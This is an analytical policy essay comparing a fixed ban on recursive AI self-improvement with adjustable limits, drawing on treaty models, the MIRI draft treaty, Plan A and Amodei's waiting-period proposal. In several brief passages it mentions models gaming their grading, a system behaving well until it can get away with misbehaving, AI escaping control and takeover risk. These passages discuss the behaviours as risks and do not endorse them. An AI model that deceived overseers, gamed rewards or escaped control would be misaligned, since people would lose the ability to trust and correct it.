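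Still, the prediction about disagreement has held up well. In September 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at Anthropic's data on how much of its work AI now does and saw no sign that an intelligence explosion was close. He argued that people would remain a bottleneck because, between tasks, they do work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. In November, Cotra read METR's findings on the same company and noted that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year. The evidence is better than Yudkowsky expected, but a legislator who read both would still have no clear signal to act on.

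### The growing reward for a breach

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models what each of two countries gains by cheating on an agreement to stop. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both hold back and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2, and the one that waits gets 0.6. If the cheat is caught in time, the other country restarts its programme and both get 1.0. Cheating therefore has the higher expected payoff unless the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%.

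What counts as "in time" depends on speed. If discoveries arrive at random at an average rate of m a month and the window for a useful response is w months, the chance of catching a breach is

1 − e^(−m × w)

With a 12-month window, inspectors need to find a breach in about 31 months on average, which gives them a 32% chance of finding it within the window. If a fast loop cut the window to one month, they would have to find breaches twelve times as fast to keep the same chance. In Gan's example, the gains from cooperation are too small to justify that much monitoring, and voluntary agreement fails once the window drops below about seven months.

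Gan made up the payoffs, so the seven months could easily be three or fifteen. The relation between speed and monitoring is more reliable. It gives countries good reason to reach an agreement before a fast loop is possible. But the same speed also makes the agreement harder to keep, because a country that fears a secret breach by its rival is tempted to move first.

### Permanent harm and simple rules

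An unnecessary ban delays new medicines and other benefits of the research, but a legislature can repeal it. Nobody can recall an AI system that has escaped human control, or an algorithm that rivals have already copied. How strong this premise is depends on how likely such a loss of control is, which experts disagree widely about. Some of the people building these systems take the risk seriously. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that, given present uncertainty about alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided. The article is about using a measure of how well models predict text to pace development, so Kaplan wants to rule out unsupervised self-improvement while considering a graduated limit on the development that leads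 to it.

A fixed rule would supply the warning sign that is otherwise missing. If everyone agrees in advance to forbid a particular act, the act itself becomes the warning, and officials don't have to persuade one another that the danger is real. Under an adjustable cap, they would have to make that case every time they tightened it, against companies that were earning more from the loop each month. Even Narayanan, who doubts that a fast loop is near, thinks a fully closed loop is arguably an easier target for regulation than thresholds based on computing power.

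A simple rule helps only if others can see a breach. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were too hard to detect. Breaches of a ban on full recursive self-improvement may be similarly hard to detect, since a company could have a person approve every change without reading it. It is difficult to word a rule that would catch this.

### A draft treaty that bans research as well as large training runs

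The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has developed the argument in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. The banned level is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen of those chips would take two years to reach the banned level.

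These limits would erode if algorithms kept improving, because a smaller run could then produce an equally capable model. At the historical rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. After about four years, that hundredfold gain could let a run too small to need approval match what now takes a run at the banned level. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) later put the rate at 16 to 60 times a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, which would shorten the wait to between 14 and 20 months. That estimate covers the computation needed to reach a level that others have already reached, so the frontier may move more slowly. But in a software-only loop with r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, the hundredfold gain would take about five months, if training efficiency improved as fast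 as everything else.

Average rates also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could undermine the treaty with little warning. The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. It does not restrict work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. An international body could adjust the thresholds and the definition of banned research as conditions changed, so even this treaty is partly graduated.

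Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't safely wait and pause later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities. Waiting also makes a pause harder to enforce. Once AI can do AI research, inspectors have to control what existing models do as well as stop people from training new ones, because a model already running could invent algorithms that defeat the limits on chips. Monitoring also takes time to set up. Inspectors could find the largest data centres within weeks, but fitting existing chips with secure monitoring devices might take one to two years after the technology was ready.

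### Deciding before the facts are in

When governments draw a line early, they know least about what they are forbidding. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the people behind a rival plan for slowing AI down, gives the hypothetical example of a long pause for safety research before the transformer existed. Researchers might have had to throw most of the results away. A slowdown that comes too early or is badly run could do net harm by using up political support and the leader's advantage over its rivals.

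The usual reply is that ignorance favours caution, because a later government can loosen a strict limit but can't reverse a catastrophe. Regulators also need knowledge to set adjustable rules. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In his scenario, the laboratory has 30 months to finish development, and meeting the cap takes at least 17 months with every chip used for safety research. If that research were half as productive as he assumes, meeting the cap would take at least 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

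The reply is convincing about which mistake is worse, but it doesn't show that an early pause would be useful. The rival plan's co-author guesses that the chance of a great future is 20% with no slowdown, 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by limits on computing power, and 95% with a well-run one of the same length. These are one person's guesses, but they carry some weight because that person worries about crude slowdowns and still prefers one to none.

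### The chips and ideas that accumulate

A ban on software research could make AI progress much faster if someone later breaks or leaves it. Companies keep buying chips during the ban, and researchers may keep finding algorithms that nobody is allowed to use. A laboratory that then breaks the rule, or a country that leaves the agreement, starts with far more chips and algorithms than it would have had when the ban began.

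The debate has centred on Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that the United States and China delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. They would pause software progress from around 2030 but keep adding chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* uses the plan's own figures to work out how much faster an intelligence explosion would then be. The world's stock of computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and about a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). Companies would also publish dangerous algorithms that they were forbidden to use, and a defector could start using them almost at once.

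This objection is strongest for people who doubt that a software-only loop would work today. If a shortage of compute for experiments currently prevents an intelligence explosion, a ban that lets chips accumulate removes that obstacle. The extra speed hardly matters to someone who thinks disaster is almost certain without a ban.

Plan A would make the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within the other's reach. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, rivals could also hold kill switches. Forethought doubts that either country would go through with destroying the other's data centres. Detecting a breach might take days, which could be too long. The country that had kept its word would also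 lose its own data centres, and eventually most of an economy that had come to depend on robots and AI, so it might well prefer to race.

Limiting chips as well is a better answer. The MIRI draft would let its governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, to stop countries from stockpiling them. Forethought leans towards capping hardware and letting software advance slowly, partly because adding chips later is easier than persuading anyone to destroy them. Forethought's approach would allow some of the research that a bright line around software forbids.

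A ban that leaves chips unlimited gets less stable the longer it lasts, because chips added during the pause would speed up a secret breach. In Gan's model of the two-country agreement, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, but only 8.6 months if it cheats a year into the pause and 5.7 if it cheats after two. The extra chips don't have to speed up development if the pause ends in an orderly restart. In Gan's model, where computing power quadruples each year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers.

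### Policing research

Research into better algorithms is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons development because it doesn't require uranium or plutonium, only a person and perhaps some ordinary-looking computing. Scher and colleagues reply that few people can do this work. The leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to progress. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors could also check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

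Testing ideas at scale still takes chips, and Plan A's supporters estimate that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. Even so, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates a risk of around 20% that a secret project would overtake the agreement's members, or come close enough to force them to respond.

Keeping track of researchers works less well when the researchers are AI systems. The MIRI draft assumed in August 2025 that existing models didn't clearly seem able to advance AI much by themselves, but OpenAI's automated research intern has since made that assumption look dated. Inspectors can't track a model through its job history, so they would have to find out what it was working on inside a company with strong reasons to keep its work secret. Scher and colleagues warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible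 if governments waited. That warning seems more plausible now than it did in 2025, though the treaty they drafted also seems harder to enforce.

### Rivals who don't stop

If only one country bans the research, another may take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan starts from a similar gap but estimates 12 months, because a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn and has to rely on its own slower research.

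A shared ban can last longer. In Gan's scenario, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for a year and 7% if both pause for two. But these figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country safely reaches AI that outperforms the best human experts. If the second country's programme remains dangerous after that, a two-year pause cuts the risk only to 79%. In that case, a ban would have to bring lasting safety improvements on both sides. It would also have to survive, and one of Plan A's authors estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years.

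### Early commitment and a ban

If the premises about speed and delay hold, a government has to set the rule and build the means to enforce it before it sees a fast loop, because deciding afterwards will be too late. It probably also has to include its main rivals in the rule and limit growth in the supply of chips.

An early rule doesn't have to be a ban. Eth and Davidson warn in their Forethought paper that it may be too late to act once companies notice software progress accelerating. Yet they suggest that companies commit in advance not to exceed some pace, such as five times the recent one, unless specific protections are in place. A cap that tightened automatically at an agreed trigger would save as much time as a ban.

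The weakest premise is therefore that a fixed ban is easier to keep than an adjustable limit. It is most plausible when people might miss the trigger or argue about whether it has occurred, because a ban already in force doesn't depend on anyone reading the warning signs correctly. So the case for a ban over an adjustable limit rests more on distrust of those signs than on the speed of the loop.

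## Why does expecting gradual progress favour adjustable limits?

People who expect gradual progress usually want limits that regulators can move, and they give these reasons:

1. AI capability will rise in steps that companies, researchers and governments can observe.
2. Each step teaches them something about the risks that they could not have learned in advance.
3. They can correct a mistake at one step before the next step makes it much worse.
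4. A ban that comes too early gives up benefits, including safety research done by AI.
5. Nobody can yet say precisely which activity to ban.

### Learning from each system

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) ties the choice of safety method to how progress is expected to unfold. OpenAI once thought that artificial general intelligence would arrive in a single leap. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it at first withheld its early language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, so it tries to make each one safe by studying the one before. In 2026, after incidents with a new long-running model, OpenAI paused the model's internal use, built tests from the failures, and found that improving the model's performance on those tests made it behave more safely.

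Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so he thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* likewise argues that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. This argument supports slowing down once models show the behaviours that researchers need to study.

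Learning step by step works best for failures that appear early and do limited damage. If a system behaved well only until it was capable enough to get away with behaving badly, people would wrongly conclude from its good record that it was safe.

### What an early ban gives up

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Ralston (2026) replies in *Stop!* that saving lives doesn't require recursive self-improvement, because companies can build specialised systems instead, such as self-driving cars or AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That is a good answer for many of the benefits, but it doesn't address how much faster a more capable general system would deliver them.

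A ban on AI doing AI research could also stop safety research that relies on AI. Researchers need capable general models to find out how such models fail, and the skills that let an AI system run a safety experiment are largely the ones that let it improve its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei adds that AI is likely to be among the best defences against other AI that people build carelessly or misuse.

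Responding to that essay, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project calls the companies' plans for AI-run safety research vague. He doubts that anyone will know how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI's help, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If he is right, an early ban would mean losing less safety research than Amodei supposes.

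### The value of keeping options open

A small example shows why the chance to learn is worth something. Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a kind of AI-run research over two periods. There is an 80% chance that the research is safe and brings benefits worth 10 per period, and a 20% chance that it is dangerous and does harm worth 60 per period. The expected value of allowing it in full is

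0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4

per period. If the government had to choose once for both periods, it should ban the research.

But the government could allow a trial at a tenth of full scale in the first period, with an expected loss of 0.4. If the trial shows whether the research is safe, the government can allow it in the second period only if it is safe, for an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8. The total is 7.6, compared with zero for the ban, a gain that economists call option value.

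| Policy | Expected value over two periods |
|---|---|
| Allow the research in full throughout | −8 |
| Ban it throughout | 0 |
| Run a small trial, then decide | 7.6 |
| Run a trial that misses the danger half the time | 1.6 |
| Run a trial with a 50% chance that dangerous research escapes and does full harm in both periods | −3.8 |
| Ban it in the first period, learn the answer from other evidence, then decide | 8 |

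The trial is worth less than the ban if dangerous research would have more than a one in three chance of leading to an escape. It is also slightly worse than a temporary ban if the government would have learned the answer anyway. So the example favours partial permission only if the trial teaches something that waiting would not and its harm stays small.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) accepts that the unintended effects of a technology are often hard to reverse, but he denies that the only choice is between AI and no AI. He recommends running small experiments while damage is still limited, and changing institutions and infrastructure so that AI is easier to withdraw later. In the example, such changes would make an escape less likely or less lasting.

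### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might cause a disaster. In their model, each sector can switch to the new technology, which improves faster than the old one. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

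A sector should switch when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × (loss over all later years if it is stuck)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers μ. In their numerical example, μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, μ has fallen to about 8%.

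The best path is therefore gradual. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption usually accelerates once a disaster looks unlikely. In the example, the old technology grows by 2% a year, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage also grows faster, and because a short delay sacrifices little relative to the large future benefits. The formula implies that it should start spreading sooner, after about nine years instead of 18, but finish later.

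All of the delay comes from irreversibility. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt the technology as soon as it became more productive. If almost none could, full adoption in the 2.6% case would take about ten years longer. The result about speed also depends on the damages being large. When the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

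The model supports rules that loosen as evidence comes in, but it gives little support to learning by doing, because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology (last row of the table above). They recognise that early use might teach more or might add to the risk, but leave both possibilities to later work. They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes set separately for each sector would correct this. If such taxes are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a "regulatory sandbox" that bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk is low enough, which is a temporary ban within an adjustable policy.

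The model covers the use of a technology, whereas a limit on self-improvement would restrict its development. The model also requires growth to stay below the rate at which people discount the future, which is 4% a year in the example. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff, with growth of about 19% a year, exceeds that rate. As growth approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero, so the model does not support gradually permitting an explosive technology.

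### Resilience instead of prohibition

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, develops the gradual view most fully. They compare AI with electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners rebuilt the factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy for similar reasons. They accept that self-improvement might make AI methods advance very quickly, but think it more likely that AI's role in AI development will keep growing gradually. In their view, both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace of progress inside laboratories matters less.

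They want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to limit harm wherever it arises. Their measures include early-warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and better cyberdefences, all of which would help even if their forecast is wrong. They oppose nonproliferation, which restricts who can obtain powerful AI, because they argue that too many organisations already know how to build it and that a world relying on its scarcity would be badly prepared if someone stole or leaked a model. They favour releasing models openly, but cautiously, because open release could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They also want policymakers to be ready to change course.

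In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that restricting access to the best models gains at most a few months, since freely downloadable models are only months behind them. They also recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But they concede that governments have neglected resilience. Building it requires many agencies to work together for years, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. This is a serious weakness in the policy they propose instead of a ban.

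Part of their case doesn't apply to self-improvement. A ban that applied to everyone would still be hard to enforce, but it would not concentrate AI in a few companies, as licensing might. The claim that risk comes mainly from deployment also fits poorly with OpenAI's experience, because the model it paused was in use only inside the company. Narayanan treats a fully closed loop differently from other automation. In September 2026 he wrote that people stay in control as long as they are involved at enough points in the process, but that this could stop being true with full recursive self-improvement.

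### Where does self-improvement begin?

A ban must define what it prohibits, and the definitions that are easiest to check tend to be the least closely related to the danger. One forecaster described this specification problem in an interview for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026).

| Possible rule | What an inspector would check | Where it fails |
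|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement without informed human approval | Whether a person understood each change | Close to the danger, but very hard to prove |
| No automated search over a model's settings | Records of experiments | Forbids harmless tuning |
| No AI-written code in the training program | The history of the code | Misses an AI that has the ideas and leaves the typing to people |
| No training on AI-generated data | The training data | Forbids a routine practice and misses better algorithms |

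Automated tuning is the mildest case of AI self-improvement. Before training a model, engineers choose settings such as how many layers the network has and how quickly its weights change. They have long used programs to search for good values. An agent that invents new network designs, tests them and keeps the best is also searching, but over a far larger range of options. There is no obvious point at which tuning becomes AI research.

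Small changes to training code pose a difficulty because they add up. Suppose an engineer asks a model to fix a bug, and the repaired program trains the next model 5% faster. The model has improved its successor, but a human directed the work and nobody would think to report such a small gain. Fifteen such repairs would double the training speed.

When models train on AI-generated data, it is unclear what counts as human involvement. A model might write a million solutions to mathematics problems, an automatic checker might discard the wrong ones, and the next model might train on the rest. People would have chosen the problems and the checker but read almost none of the solutions. In some of the systems Chen and colleagues survey, the model also invents the problems. Other agents improve without training, by rewriting their own instructions, tools and stored notes, so a rule about training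 would not cover them.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes a process spread across many specialised tools, which researchers increasingly link together, and contrasts it with the older picture of a single machine that rewrites itself. If this description is right, a legislator cannot simply forbid one kind of machine.

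Supporters of a ban can reply that laws often set sharp limits on things that change gradually. People mature gradually, but a legal adult age of 18 still works, partly because birth dates are easy to check and impossible to change. A company, by contrast, can rearrange its research to stay within the law. An adjustable limit has the same difficulty, since a cap on the share of chips used to train agent-designed models still requires someone to decide which models agents designed. But the regulator can correct that definition within weeks. A ban could have much of the same advantage if the legislature kept the prohibition fixed and let a regulator update the definition, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

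### Pressure to loosen the limit

Adjustable limits may drift upward. A company under a cap loses money every month, so it has a strong reason to lobby for a higher one, while the people the cap protects can't point to the disaster it prevented. The company can also cite competitors and foreign rivals each time it asks for an increase.

Anthropic's first voluntary limit gives some idea of what a company chooses for itself. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, relays a comparison by Reuters: the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had listed its shares only weeks earlier. The limit is too new to show drift, but it started well below what Amodei recommends for everyone.

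One remedy is to make a cap harder to loosen than to tighten. A regulator might be able to lower the cap by order but need a public hearing and a legislative vote to raise it, or the cap could fall automatically unless the regulator renewed it. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Those industries had frequent, visible accidents that sustained support for the rules. An AI regulator might have to keep a cap in place through years in which nothing went wrong.

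Lobbying can weaken a ban too, as the retreat on encryption shows. But a legislature has to repeal a ban in public, while a regulator can raise a cap many times without much notice. The objection is therefore strong against a cap that one agency can move freely in either direction, but much weaker against one that is hard to raise.

### Dependence on the companies' own information

Regulators need evidence to adjust a limit, and the companies hold most of it. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it might help competitors.

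Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, so that they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily and wants governments to require it of other companies. A legal requirement is important because evaluators who depend on a company's consent can lose their access when they are most critical. Protecting trade secrets is a poor reason to withhold evidence from a regulator who can keep it confidential.

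Better access doesn't settle what the evidence means, and that matters more for an adjustable cap than for a ban already in force.

### Many acceptable steps

Each increase in a limit can look reasonable while the total risk becomes very large. If every new model carried a 2% chance of catastrophe and regulators accepted it each time, the probability of at least one catastrophe would reach about 50% after 35 models.

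Olle Häggström (2026), in a post about Amodei's proposals, compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 km/h isn't enough, and that the driver has to stop because he doesn't know where the edge is. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström changed the reduced speed in his analogy from 50 to 85 km/h.

Regulators could limit the total risk instead of judging each step separately. If they capped it at 10% for all future models, they could approve five with a risk of 2% each. But nobody can measure these probabilities well, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such estimates have no meaningful basis. A run of safe steps may also reassure people too much. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a disaster that is coming could strike at any time, so each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. But if the danger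 appears only above some level of capability, people learn little about the next model from safe ones below that level. Häggström's comparison fits that case better than cases where smaller failures give warning, as they did with the model that OpenAI paused.

### Gradual progress can still be fast

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* uses Mount Everest to illustrate that continuous progress can still be fast. No point on the mountain's face is much higher than the points a millimetre away, but the face is still steep. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them, and to become significantly superhuman within another year.

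The word "continuous" causes much of the confusion. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticises OpenAI for using the word without making clear how fast it expected progress to be. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of a report on AGI safety, is more explicit, assuming that capability will not jump unless computing power or research effort does. But AI can itself do research, so research effort could grow extremely quickly, leaving developers very little calendar time to notice a problem and react.

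Expecting gradual progress need not be reassuring, as Christiano's views show. He defined slow takeoff but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Models can learn to do this even if their capabilities improve gradually.

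The interval between steps therefore matters to regulators as much as the size of the steps. Suppose regulators need three months to test a new model and decide whether to adjust the limit. If models arrive every six months, they can finish assessing one before the next appears. If models arrive every six weeks, two more will have appeared by the time the first assessment is done, and each model may have helped to build the next. An adjustable limit can still work at that pace, but only if it also holds back the next model until the assessment is complete.

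## Which view of speed do the rules now proposed assume?

Few of the rules now proposed include a forecast of takeoff speed. Their assumptions become clearer in a scenario where AI research accelerates sharply and officials do nothing for six months. Some proposals would block AI self-improvement for that whole period, while others would let it continue more slowly or up to a ceiling. By early December 2026, the only limits in operation were ones Anthropic had placed on itself.

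### Bans that last until someone approves

In March 2024, Chinese and Western AI scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines. One of these rules out AI that copies or upgrades itself unless people explicitly approve the step and help with it. The statement had no legal force, and a company today could argue that it already complies, because people choose the research and approve each new model. The wording would also permit very fast self-improvement as long as people kept approving it.

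Two official calls followed in September 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, urged countries to press companies to limit the use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. Heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. World leaders also called for an international institution to govern AI. Brakel (2026) responded to the joint statement in *We must pressure AI companies*, on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. He repeats Türk's demand and describes the statement as the first recognition by heads of state that companies cannot manage the risks alone.

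Türk's call to act "immediately" makes most sense if waiting for more evidence is dangerous. But pressure on companies is a weak way to control fast self-improvement, since the companies decide how much to concede. A new institution would take even longer to have an effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency was established more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. On that timetable, an AI agency would arrive in 2030, which is early enough only if progress is gradual or governments agree on temporary measures in the meantime.

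The Human Control Over AI Act, planned by Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, would outlaw recursively self-improving models, along with any model that rewrites its own main goals or the controls that contain it and shut it down (Stan, 2026, *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and regulate the chips that frontier laboratories use. Independent auditors inside each laboratory would report to the agency, and employees who disabled safeguards or kill switches would face criminal penalties.

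Khanna announced the plan in late September and shared a summary but not the text. The ban's scope will depend largely on how the text defines recursive self-improvement. The summary describes a ban on *models* that improve themselves, which a court could read as covering nearly every frontier model or none.

If the definition works, the bill suits a fast loop well, because the ban applies without anyone having to detect an acceleration and stays in place if the agency delays. The bill is less suited to a fast loop that starts soon, because Congress has to pass it first.

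Once the agency starts granting approvals, the ban becomes a licensing system. If each approval took three months, a company would wait three months before using a new model to build the next, much as it would under a fixed waiting period, except that the agency could also refuse. After the first approval, the law's strictness would depend on the agency's test for approval, which a later administration could loosen without repealing anything.

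### Amodei's speed limit

Companies tend to prefer "pacing". Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, describes this as choosing how fast AI develops, speeding up when security and resilience are adequate and slowing down when they are not. He considers pacing better than a pause that leaves the world in a worse position, but on 18 November he complained that nobody knew how it would work. Within two weeks, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed a mechanism.

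Dario Amodei thinks recursive self-improvement covers a wide range of activities. At one end, Anthropic has for years used models to make chip operations more efficient and to write code that filters data. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other end, and Amodei thinks no company should attempt it, although he considers stopping AI development altogether infeasible and undesirable. He wants a principled line between these two ends.

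He proposes a waiting period, in the passage that Häggström quotes, of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could help improve future frontier models. An agency could later make the period much longer. The waiting period is one of five principles for legislation, and Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, sets out the rest. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally, admit outside evaluators, and submit to tests by a government or licensed body that could block internal training as well as release. Capability thresholds would also stop companies from training or deploying models whose safety and security had not kept pace.

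Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he also said the 14-day period could get longer.

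Amodei thinks AI may be capable of full recursive self-improvement in the near future, so he isn't assuming a slow start. But the waiting period ends automatically after 60 days. Unless the agency has acted by then, the company may use the model to develop its successor, even if evaluators have found a problem. The proposal therefore assumes that people can recognise a dangerous model within 60 days, which is plausible if each model is a modest step beyond the last. If they miss the danger, the powers to block training could still help, but only if someone used them in time.

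### What a fixed wait does to shorter generations

A waiting period has an attractive property that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Let T be the time a laboratory needs to get from one model to the next, and W the length of the wait. If all progress towards the next model stops during the wait, each generation takes

(T + W) / T

times as long as before.

| Wait | Six-month generations | Two-month generations | Two-week generations |
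|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times as long | 1.2 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 60 days | 1.3 times as long | 2 times as long | 5.3 times as long |
| 90 days | 1.5 times as long | 2.5 times as long | 7.4 times as long |

A 14-day wait adds little to the schedule when each model takes six months to develop, but it doubles the time between models when development takes two weeks. A wait limits the pace more than development does once it is the longer of the two, so a 90-day rule would become the main limit when development took less than three months. This would happen even if no regulator noticed the acceleration.

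Generations may already be that short. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, points to three unreleased models in Anthropic's latest charts, dated August, September and November 2026. The last is clearly more capable than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The three models are about six weeks apart on average. At that spacing, a 14-day wait would make each generation up to 1.3 times as long, a 60-day wait up to 2.3 times and a 90-day wait up to three times. But the models may not be three full generations, because a company can train several versions side by side, and some might be too small an advance to trigger the rule.

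A fixed wait also sets a minimum generation time. Even if designing and training a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. On Ord's argument, this minimum rules out growth towards infinity, but progress could still be fast. If every generation doubled the level of software, 26 generations would multiply it by 67 million, six by 64 and four by 16.

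These figures flatter the waiting period, because research wouldn't stop. The laboratory could carry on with its previous model, which might be nearly as good. To see how much difference this makes, take the fast loop from earlier, with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month, and suppose that each doubling is a new model and that the starting model has already served its wait. In the first six months the loop would complete these numbers of doublings:

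| Wait | If research stops during each wait | If research continues with the newest permitted model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| 14 days | 5 | 6 |
| 60 days | 2 | 3 |
| 90 days | 2 | 3 |

If research continues, a 14-day wait cuts the six-month gain from roughly 500-fold to 64-fold, and either of the longer waits cuts it to 8-fold. The 60-day wait comes within a day of allowing a fourth doubling, so the two longer waits differ more than the shared 8-fold figure reflects. These estimates share the flaws of the basic model, which assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. If extra researchers add less than that, an older model is a better substitute for a new one, and the wait holds back progress less.

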